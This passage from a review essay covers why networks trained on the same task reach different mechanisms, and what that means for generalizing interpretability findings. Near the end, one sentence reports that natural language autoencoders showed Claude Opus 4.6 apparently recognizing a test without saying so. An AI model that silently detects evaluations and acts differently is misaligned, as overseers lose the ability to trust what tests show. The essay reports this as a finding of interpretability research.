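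These shared arrangements help predict how a new network will behave. Someone who knows only that the network stores three bits in eight stable fixed points can expect a small change to its state to fade and a large enough one to flip a bit.

However, the method could only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers left out the fewer than 10% that had an unusual number. These are the networks most likely to work differently from the rest.

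The study gives another reason to distrust similarity scores. On the adding task, a trained network's SVCCA similarity to an untrained network could be higher than its similarity to another trained network with a different activation function.

### Tasks with several common solutions

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found more variety. They trained 400 networks on each of three tasks, with the same settings except for size, which ranged from 20 to 50 neurons. In one task, the network receives two pulses and must respond after an equal interval, so if the pulses are 30 steps apart, it must respond 30 steps after the second.

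Some networks time both intervals with the same sequence of activity. The first pulse starts the sequence, which ends in the response, and the second pulse moves the activity back to an earlier point in it. If the second pulse comes too late, the sequence finishes and the network responds without it. Other networks use a separate sequence for each interval. Between the pulses, their activity enters a limit cycle, a loop that can repeat indefinitely.

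Both kinds of network perform well on the training intervals of 20 to 50 steps, and they respond differently only when the intervals are longer. Turner and colleagues reduced each network to a diagram of its main states and the transitions between them, and four diagrams covered 93% of the 400 networks. Two of these diagrams differ only in what happens after the response, so the number of solutions depends partly on whether that difference counts.

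Turner and colleagues also tested the adding task that Maheswaranathan and colleagues had used, and found that the networks' solutions differed only in degree. They suggest that tasks like this one produce more uniform solutions because they require an informative output at every step. The timing task requires one only at the end, which leaves the network less constrained before then. This conjecture would explain why the two studies reached such different conclusions.

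Networks trained on the same task can also share some features and differ in others. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. In every network, the pattern of neurons behind the slowest rhythm was distinct from the others. The overlap in neurons among the three faster rhythms varied between training runs.

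### Measuring the spread at three levels

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined what makes solutions more or less varied. They used four tasks: remembering several bits, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each of 68 combinations of task and settings, they trained 50 networks with different seeds, 3,400 in total. They stopped training shortly after the error reached the task's threshold, so the networks in each comparison performed about equally well.

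The researchers measured three kinds of variation:

- **Weights.** They compared two networks' recurrent weight matrices by the distance min ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖, where P can reorder the neurons in any way.
- **Dynamics.** For each network, they fitted a matrix A that predicts how its activity changes from one step to the next. They then rotated one network's matrix to match the other's as closely as possible and measured the remaining distance.
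- **Behavior.** They tested the networks on trials twice as long as those in training, or with twice the delay in the comparison task. They then calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors.

They also measured a within-model baseline for the dynamics by comparing two halves of the activity from a single network. The distances between halves were, on average, about a tenth of those between networks.

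The table shows how four changes affected the variation between networks.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behavior on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Less varied | More varied | Less varied |
| Stronger feature learning | Less varied | More varied | More varied |
| Larger network | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |
| Regularization | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |

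Huang and colleagues made tasks harder mainly by adding inputs and outputs for the network to handle at once. In the comparison task, they also tried a longer delay and an extra output. Networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics, which supports Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions. The networks' weights varied more, probably because harder tasks moved them further from their random starting values.

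Feature learning is the degree to which training reshapes a network's internal features. A network can solve some tasks mostly with its initial random features, in which case its weights change little. Huang and colleagues strengthened feature learning by scaling down the network's output and raising the learning rate. The networks' dynamics became more alike on ordinary trials, but their errors on longer trials varied more from network to network. Average errors on longer trials also rose in three of the tasks, so the researchers suspect that the networks had fitted the training trials too closely. Networks can therefore have similar dynamics on familiar inputs and still behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

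Making a network larger normally weakens feature learning, which makes dynamics vary more between networks, whereas size itself makes them more alike. To separate these effects, the researchers adjusted the training so that feature learning stayed roughly constant as size increased. Without this adjustment, larger networks did not always work more alike. On the three-bit task, the largest networks learned weaker features, and their dynamics became more varied.

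Two kinds of regularization, which adds a penalty to the training error, made the networks more alike at all three levels. One penalty favored weight matrices built from a few simple patterns, and the other pushed many weights toward zero. Weight decay, another penalty on weights, also made attention heads more stable across seeds in the deeper transformers.

### How far to trust the three measures

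The results for weights are the least reliable. The distance measure accounts for reordered neurons but not for reversed signs. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, including its bias, leaves the network's output unchanged. The distance between the original and altered networks would still not be zero. Doubling every weight in two networks would also double the distance between them. This sensitivity to scale could exaggerate the effects of harder tasks, which produce larger weight changes, and of regularization, which shrinks weights.

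The effect of network size on weight differences is partly an artifact of the measure. If the corresponding weights of two networks with n neurons typically differ by s, the distance between their n × n matrices is about ns. Huang and colleagues divided this distance by the number of weights, n², which gives s/n. Increasing n from 64 to 256 would therefore cut the score to a quarter even if individual weights differed as much as before.

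The behavioral measure can miss differences between networks' outputs. If one network's output is too high by 1 and another's is too low by 1, both have a squared error of 1, so the measure shows no variation between them. Comparing the outputs directly would reveal the difference.

The results for dynamics are stronger. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained to predict a chaotic system. They also found that harder tasks had this effect in a more complex architecture, although they tested this only on sine waves. Similarity measured with SVCCA did not consistently follow the pattern, so the conclusion applies to how activity changes over time, not to every aspect of the representations.

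Researchers can therefore measure and partly control the spread of solutions, which the task alone does not determine. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) suggests using larger networks, regularization or harder tasks to find shared mechanisms, and smaller networks or weaker feature learning to imitate the differences between animals. But a mechanism that recurs under heavy regularization may be less common in networks trained without it.

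### Settings that select a mechanism

Training settings can also change which solution is most common. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, studied networks that must wait for a set time and then respond. Some networks pass through a region of slow points, which delays the response. Others follow a limit cycle that reaches the response at the right moment. Both kinds give equivalent results during the trial, but afterward the first kind settles, while the second repeats its cycle and responds again.

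In small examples, low learning rates tended to produce slow points and higher ones tended to produce limit cycles. Kurtkaya and colleagues explain this with a simplified model. In the model, the highest learning rate that can produce slow points falls with the fourth to fifth power of the delay, so doubling the delay would cut that rate by a factor of 16 to 32. They trained more than 35,000 networks on related tasks to test how learning depends on the delay and the learning rate.

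A small change to the task had a similar effect. When the researchers extended the training trials briefly beyond the response, most networks learned limit cycles, although they performed about as well as before. One network's mechanism changed from slow points to a limit cycle during training.

### Solutions that ordinary training misses

*KPFlow* (2025) describes a simplicity bias in recurrent networks, which tend to learn simple arrangements of stable states and reuse them when trained on several tasks. This bias makes the networks easier to explain and helps explanations transfer, but it can also lead every seed to the same solution even when others would work.

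Qian and Pehlevan's 2025 study looked for the missing solutions. They trained an ordinary network, then trained a second one on the same task with an added penalty:

total loss = task error + λS.

Here S measures how well a weighted sum of the new network's activities can predict the first network's activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The comparison leaves out the part of the activity that directly drives the output, since any two accurate networks must share it. A third network was trained with a penalty for resembling either of the first two.

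The direction of the prediction matters because, if S measured how well the old network predicted the new one, the new network could lower S by adding irrelevant activity while keeping the usual solution.

For comparison, the researchers trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. On each task, these networks learned essentially the same solution, while the networks trained with the penalty learned different ones. On the three-bit task, the first alternative had no stable fixed point for any of the eight memories and relied on oscillating activity instead. On a task that requires remembering an angle, ordinary networks stored the angle in a ring of fixed points, but the first alternative stored it in a pattern that rotated over time.

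The eight stable fixed points that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found across architectures are therefore not necessary for the task, but another network trained in the usual way will probably have them.

The alternatives don't match the ordinary networks exactly. On the three-bit task, their outputs were slightly less accurate, and a looser match allows more solutions. Ordinary networks usually did better under training conditions, but the first alternative for the angle task did better when noise was high and the angle had to be held for longer. Paclet and Duprat (2026) argue in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* that only tests under new conditions can show whether solutions are different or interchangeable. By that standard, at least some of these alternatives are different. The study has only two alternatives per task, so it shows that other solutions exist but not how many.

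### Efficient and robust memories

If a task has many solutions, something must determine which one a network or a brain uses. In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) consider three possible constraints: small weights, low activity and resistance to noise. In their simplest task, a network receives a number and reproduces it after a delay.

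Two small networks show why these constraints conflict. Suppose each must output 1 at the fourth time step. The first holds the value in one neuron, which feeds back to itself with a strength of 1. The second passes a much smaller value along a chain of four neurons, and each connection multiplies it by 10.

| | Holding the value | Passing it along a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at each step | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 |
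| Total squared activity | 4 | 1.01 |
| Total squared recurrent weights | 1 | 300 |
| Change in the output from an error of 0.001 at the first step | 0.001 | 1 |

The chain needs much less activity but has larger weights, and it amplifies an early error until it is as large as the answer. At every step of the chain, the activity multiplied by the amplification still to come equals 1 (0.001 × 1,000, then 0.01 × 100, and so on). Lower activity therefore requires more amplification, which also affects noise. Qian and Pehlevan prove a general version of this for linear networks:

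Eₓ × E_q ≥ τ²,

where Eₓ is the total squared activity, E_q is the total squared sensitivity of the output to noise, and τ is the length of the delay.

The linear network that best keeps its weights small holds the number in a single persistent pattern, much like the solutions that ordinary training finds. Networks that keep activity low instead pass the number through many patterns and amplify it just before the response. Nonlinear networks showed the same tradeoff. When Qian and Pehlevan put more emphasis on reducing activity, the stable fixed points eventually disappeared, and the networks relied on brief, precisely timed activity.

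In linear networks optimized for low activity, the patterns with the most activity did not have the most influence on the output. Measures such as CKA could therefore rate two networks as very similar even if they differ in the small signals that determine their answers.

Mouse brains may use a solution between the extremes. Qian and Pehlevan trained networks to reproduce one signal from motor cortex recordings of mice remembering whether to respond left or right. They varied the balance between low activity and small weights, then tested how well the networks predicted a later part of the signal that was left out of training. Networks with an intermediate balance predicted it best, and the networks needed noise during training to keep their memories stable through longer delays. This fits the idea that brains face several constraints at once, but it does not show which ones shaped the mouse's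 circuit. These tasks also require remembering only one thing, and the tradeoffs could change with more.

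## Arguing from one model to many

The evidence from lobsters, algebra networks and recurrent networks can be turned into a skeptical argument about interpretability:

1. Behavior does not fix mechanism. Two networks can behave alike and work differently.
2. Training from different seeds reaches different mechanisms.
3. Interpretability claims concern those mechanisms.
4. A claim based on one model therefore says little about other models.

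An explanation of one model can be correct even if it doesn't transfer to others. For example, a researcher could be right about all 26 heads in the Mary-and-John circuit and still know little about another model with the same behavior.

### Whether behavior fixes mechanism

Two networks have the same behavior only relative to some test. Paclet and Duprat make this point about animals, arguing that whether two systems have the same function depends on which output the observer chooses to compare. A critic of the skeptical argument could add that wider tests would expose any real difference in mechanism. Biderman and colleagues cite a study of hundreds of small models in which attention patterns correlated with the models' behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

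Even testing two models on every possible input would not always show whether they use the same mechanism, since small ReLU networks can have identical outputs and still respond differently to ablation. Researchers compare language models on only a limited set of prompts, so they can miss many more differences.

So models with the same behavior can work differently, but the skeptic also needs to show that they often do.

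### Whether training finds different mechanisms

Training produces some of the networks that could do a task more often than others. Qian and Pehlevan found unusual solutions only after they penalized recurrent networks for resembling earlier ones. If ordinary training almost never reaches a solution, the existence of that solution is no reason to doubt an explanation of an ordinarily trained model.

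Many differences in weights also make no difference to the computation. In Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, "degeneracy" means this kind of freedom in the weights. One source of it is a fixed relationship between activations. Suppose one neuron's activation a₂ is always twice another's, a₁. The next layer receives

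w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ = (w₁ + 2w₂)a₁,

so the weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all give 5a₁. A similar freedom arises when several ReLU neurons are active on exactly the same inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues propose describing networks in a form that such changes leave unaffected, which would remove some of the apparent differences between seeds.

But the three sets of weights give the same result only on inputs where a₂ = 2a₁. On an unusual input with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, they give 5, 3 and 1.

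Networks trained from different seeds can also differ in more than their weights. Networks trained on the group S5 learned different representations, and Turner and colleagues' timing networks fell into several clusters with different dynamics. On other tasks, nearly all networks learned the same general solution. The skeptic therefore has a strong case that details such as a head's layer don't transfer, but a weaker one about the overall algorithm, which varies between seeds on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

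### How far the comparison with animals goes

Networks and animals reach their parameters in different ways. Evolution selects animals whose circuits work well enough for them to survive and reproduce. During an animal's life, its neurons also replace their channels and keep their activity within a working range by adjusting how many of each kind they make, a process called homeostasis. If many combinations of conductances give suitable activity, homeostasis can settle on any of them.

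Several differences should make trained networks more alike than animals:

- **Shared training.** Models trained from different seeds have the same loss, optimizer and usually the same data. Animals of one species differ in both genes and experience.
- **Detailed feedback.** A language model's loss depends on its prediction of every token in the training text. A neuron's homeostasis probably responds to a few summary signals, such as its calcium level, which many combinations of conductances could satisfy.
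- **Pressure toward particular solutions.** Weight decay favors small weights even among networks that predict equally well, and it made attention heads more consistent in deeper models.

Other differences should make networks less alike:

- **No inherited wiring plan.** Lobsters have the same identifiable neurons because they inherit similar instructions for building them. In a transformer, any head in a layer could take on a given role, and the random starting weights help decide which one does.
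- **More room to vary.** GPT-2 small has millions of times as many weights as the simulated pyloric circuit has conductances. Size can also work the other way, since larger recurrent networks had more similar dynamics when feature learning stayed constant.
- **A narrower range of conditions.** Crab circuits have to work in warm and cold water. Ordinary training does not test a network with a head removed or on inputs unlike its data, so nothing directly pushes models to agree there.

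Nobody can add these up to get a net effect. Only comparisons between trained networks can show how often training leads to different mechanisms.

Networks also differ from lobsters and other animals in that they can be copied exactly. Everyone who runs GPT-2 small has the same weights, so an explanation of that model covers every copy. Even neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons in hardware, vary because their transistors are not manufactured exactly alike, as *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) notes.

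### What interpretability claims are about

An interpretability claim can leave out the details that vary between models. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14M, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4, which connect adjectives such as "quick" and "brown" to the noun "fox". The head numbers are arbitrary and may not recur after retraining, but another model might well have heads with the same function at a similar depth.

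This is a good objection, but rewording a claim does not add evidence for it. Someone who studies Pythia-14M and concludes that "transformers have noun phrase heads" has made a broader claim with evidence from only one model. Some uses, such as disabling particular heads, also depend on the details of the individual model.

Choosing a more general description also means deciding which differences to ignore. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who compare models across seeds implicitly treat seed-specific details as noise. That is reasonable if the models vary slightly around one mechanism, but not if they fall into distinct groups, because an average over the groups might describe none of the models. Some studies that Biderman and colleagues cite found such groups.

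### What a sample of models can show

One example is sometimes enough to support a general claim. A chemist can measure the melting point of one sample of pure copper and expect other samples to match, because chemists already know that melting point doesn't vary between samples of a pure metal. Researchers have somewhat similar knowledge about induction heads, which they have found in many models, and they can partly explain why these heads recur. For a newly discovered circuit, they usually have to check more models before generalizing.

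Suppose a share q of all models lacks the circuit, and researchers check n models at random. The chance that all n have the circuit is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Models checked, all with the circuit | Share of models that could still lack it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 25 | 11% |
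| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

The figure for five models means that if 45% of models lacked the circuit, five chosen at random would all have it about one time in 20. It is not an estimate of the share that lack the circuit, which could be zero. The calculation uses only the number of models, so a good explanation of why training produces the circuit can justify more confidence that other models have it.

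The model in which researchers discovered the circuit should not count toward n. They are asking about this circuit because that model has it, so that model could not have failed the test. If they find the circuit in five other models, n is 5 rather than 6. A study of a single model has n = 0 and sets no limit.

Small samples can easily miss unusual models. Two of the 50 PolyPythias runs (4%) trained abnormally. At that rate, a random sample of nine runs would include no abnormal ones about 69% of the time.

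### Which models form a random sample

The calculation assumes that the models were drawn independently and at random from the models the claim is about. Models trained from randomly chosen seeds nearly meet this assumption, but only for claims about one training recipe. Nine seeds of Pythia-160M can support a claim about models trained like Pythia-160M, but they don't give the same guarantee for larger models or models trained on other data.

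Checkpoints from the same training run are not independent models. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats the run as the unit of replication and its checkpoints as repeated measurements. Counting checkpoints as separate models can make the evidence look far stronger than it is. If a circuit appeared in all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia run, the formula would give an upper limit of 2% if a researcher counted each checkpoint as a model, but 95% if they counted the run once.

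Released language models are not a random sample either. Trott notes that research or commercial interests determine which models exist, and researchers have no clear account of what a representative sample would be. Developers also borrow one another's designs and data, build new models from old ones, and rarely release failed runs. If 50 released models include 30 fine-tuned versions of the same base model, those 30 may share a circuit only because they inherited it. Finding the circuit in all 50 would then be much weaker evidence than the 6% in the table suggests.

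### Standards for replication

Before comparing two training recipes, researchers need to know how much the results of one recipe vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measures this by repeating a fine-tuning run with the same data and settings but different seeds. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual reported error, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. An interpretability study could use the same design to test whether two models' circuits differ more than the circuits from two runs that differ only in seed.

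Researchers can also commit to a test before they see the new results. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) examines a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to spot employees who misuse their access. The study repeated the fine-tuning with three new seeds, trained an SAE for each model, and selected five features from each SAE by the original procedure. It then ran two tests, declared in advance, on the same 600 samples of user activity. The original result replicated for only one of the three seeds.

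All three models started from the same pretrained weights, so they should have been easier to match than models trained separately from scratch. But only 64 to 73 of the 600 samples qualified for the tests, and a real effect can be hard to detect with so few. Each model also had its own SAE, so the failures could come from the SAEs rather than the models.

A match between models is also uninformative if the method would find the circuit in almost any network. For example, a method that reports a certain circuit in 80% of untrained networks would find it in all five of a sample of five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying the same method to a network with the same architecture and random weights. The paper calls this check a low bar, since a method can pass it and still fail to single out one explanation.

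Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability findings by five standards, one of which is stability. They mainly measure stability by repeating the interpretability method with several seeds and averaging the similarity between each pair of results. A finding could be perfectly stable in one model by this measure and still be absent from every other. They also call for varying training details in their broader protocol, but set no minimum number of separately trained models. A study that makes general claims should report repetitions of both the interpretability method and the training, and state the number of training runs separately.

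Other proposals would make it easier to compare studies. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much to compare them directly. The paper calls for a public platform where researchers can post critiques, replications and negative results, and track which claims depend on which others. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) offer open-source software for running and reproducing interpretability experiments, and use it to reproduce two established studies. Such software could also make it easier to repeat an analysis on more models.

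### Explaining only the model in use

Whether interpretations transfer matters little if interpretability only has to explain the model that people are using. Two leading teams have moved in this direction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic. One of the Anthropic team's tasks is to investigate unwanted behavior, which often means finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators need to know what happened in that model, whether or not the same thing would happen in others.

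Automation strengthens the case for interpreting each model separately. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of a language model to explain the original. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model appeared to recognize a test without saying so. Each new model gets its own pair of copies, so researchers don't have to assume that an explanation of an earlier model still applies.

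Trott agrees that generalization is not a concern for someone who wants to describe only one model, but argues that most interpretability research aims to do more than that. Trott also argues that even if automation made it practical to study each model separately, a theory of what carries over between models would still help make sense of the separate findings. That is a good reason for scientists to want such a theory, but a developer who only needs to know whether one model is safe might reasonably do without it.

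The developer still has to generalize about the method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the written explanations became more informative during training for three Claude models. One company made all three, so they are not a random sample, and even if they were, the method could still fail in up to 63% of models by the formula. Developers can reduce this risk by checking the explanations on each new model, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they used independent methods to corroborate their findings about Claude Opus 4.6.

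Explaining only the model in use makes most sense when each explanation takes little work. Barez and colleagues contrast the pragmatic approach with "ambitious interpretability", which seeks a complete account of a model's computation. Such an account takes a lot of work, and the more work an explanation takes, the more its value depends on whether it transfers to other models.

### Studying training and many runs

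Biderman and colleagues take the opposite position, that a science of AI must study how training produces a model's behavior. An account of that process could cover every model it produces. They would measure progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a model's properties before training ends, intervening when training goes wrong, and designing training to produce the properties people want.

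Neurons that respond to a single class of image illustrate the risk of studying only finished models. They once seemed a promising way to understand image classifiers. Later research found that they can harm performance, and a study of training explained them as leftovers from its early stages. Someone who looked only at the finished network could describe such a neuron correctly and still misunderstand its importance.

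Biderman and colleagues accept that urgent safety problems call for fixes to finished models, but argue that such fixes often fail under new conditions and should not replace research on training. They also worry that if AI systems automate research without producing theories people can understand, models will improve while their failures remain unexplained. They answer the objection that neural networks are too complex for theory by citing scaling laws, which already predict a model's loss from its size and computing budget.

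Predicting mechanisms may be much harder than predicting loss. Developers can rarely afford to train many copies of their largest models, so they would have to extrapolate from smaller or partly trained ones. Biderman and colleagues describe an attempt to do this for memorization by forecasting which training passages a large model could repeat word for word. Partly trained copies of the large model gave better forecasts than fully trained smaller models, but neither was good enough, and the problem remains open.
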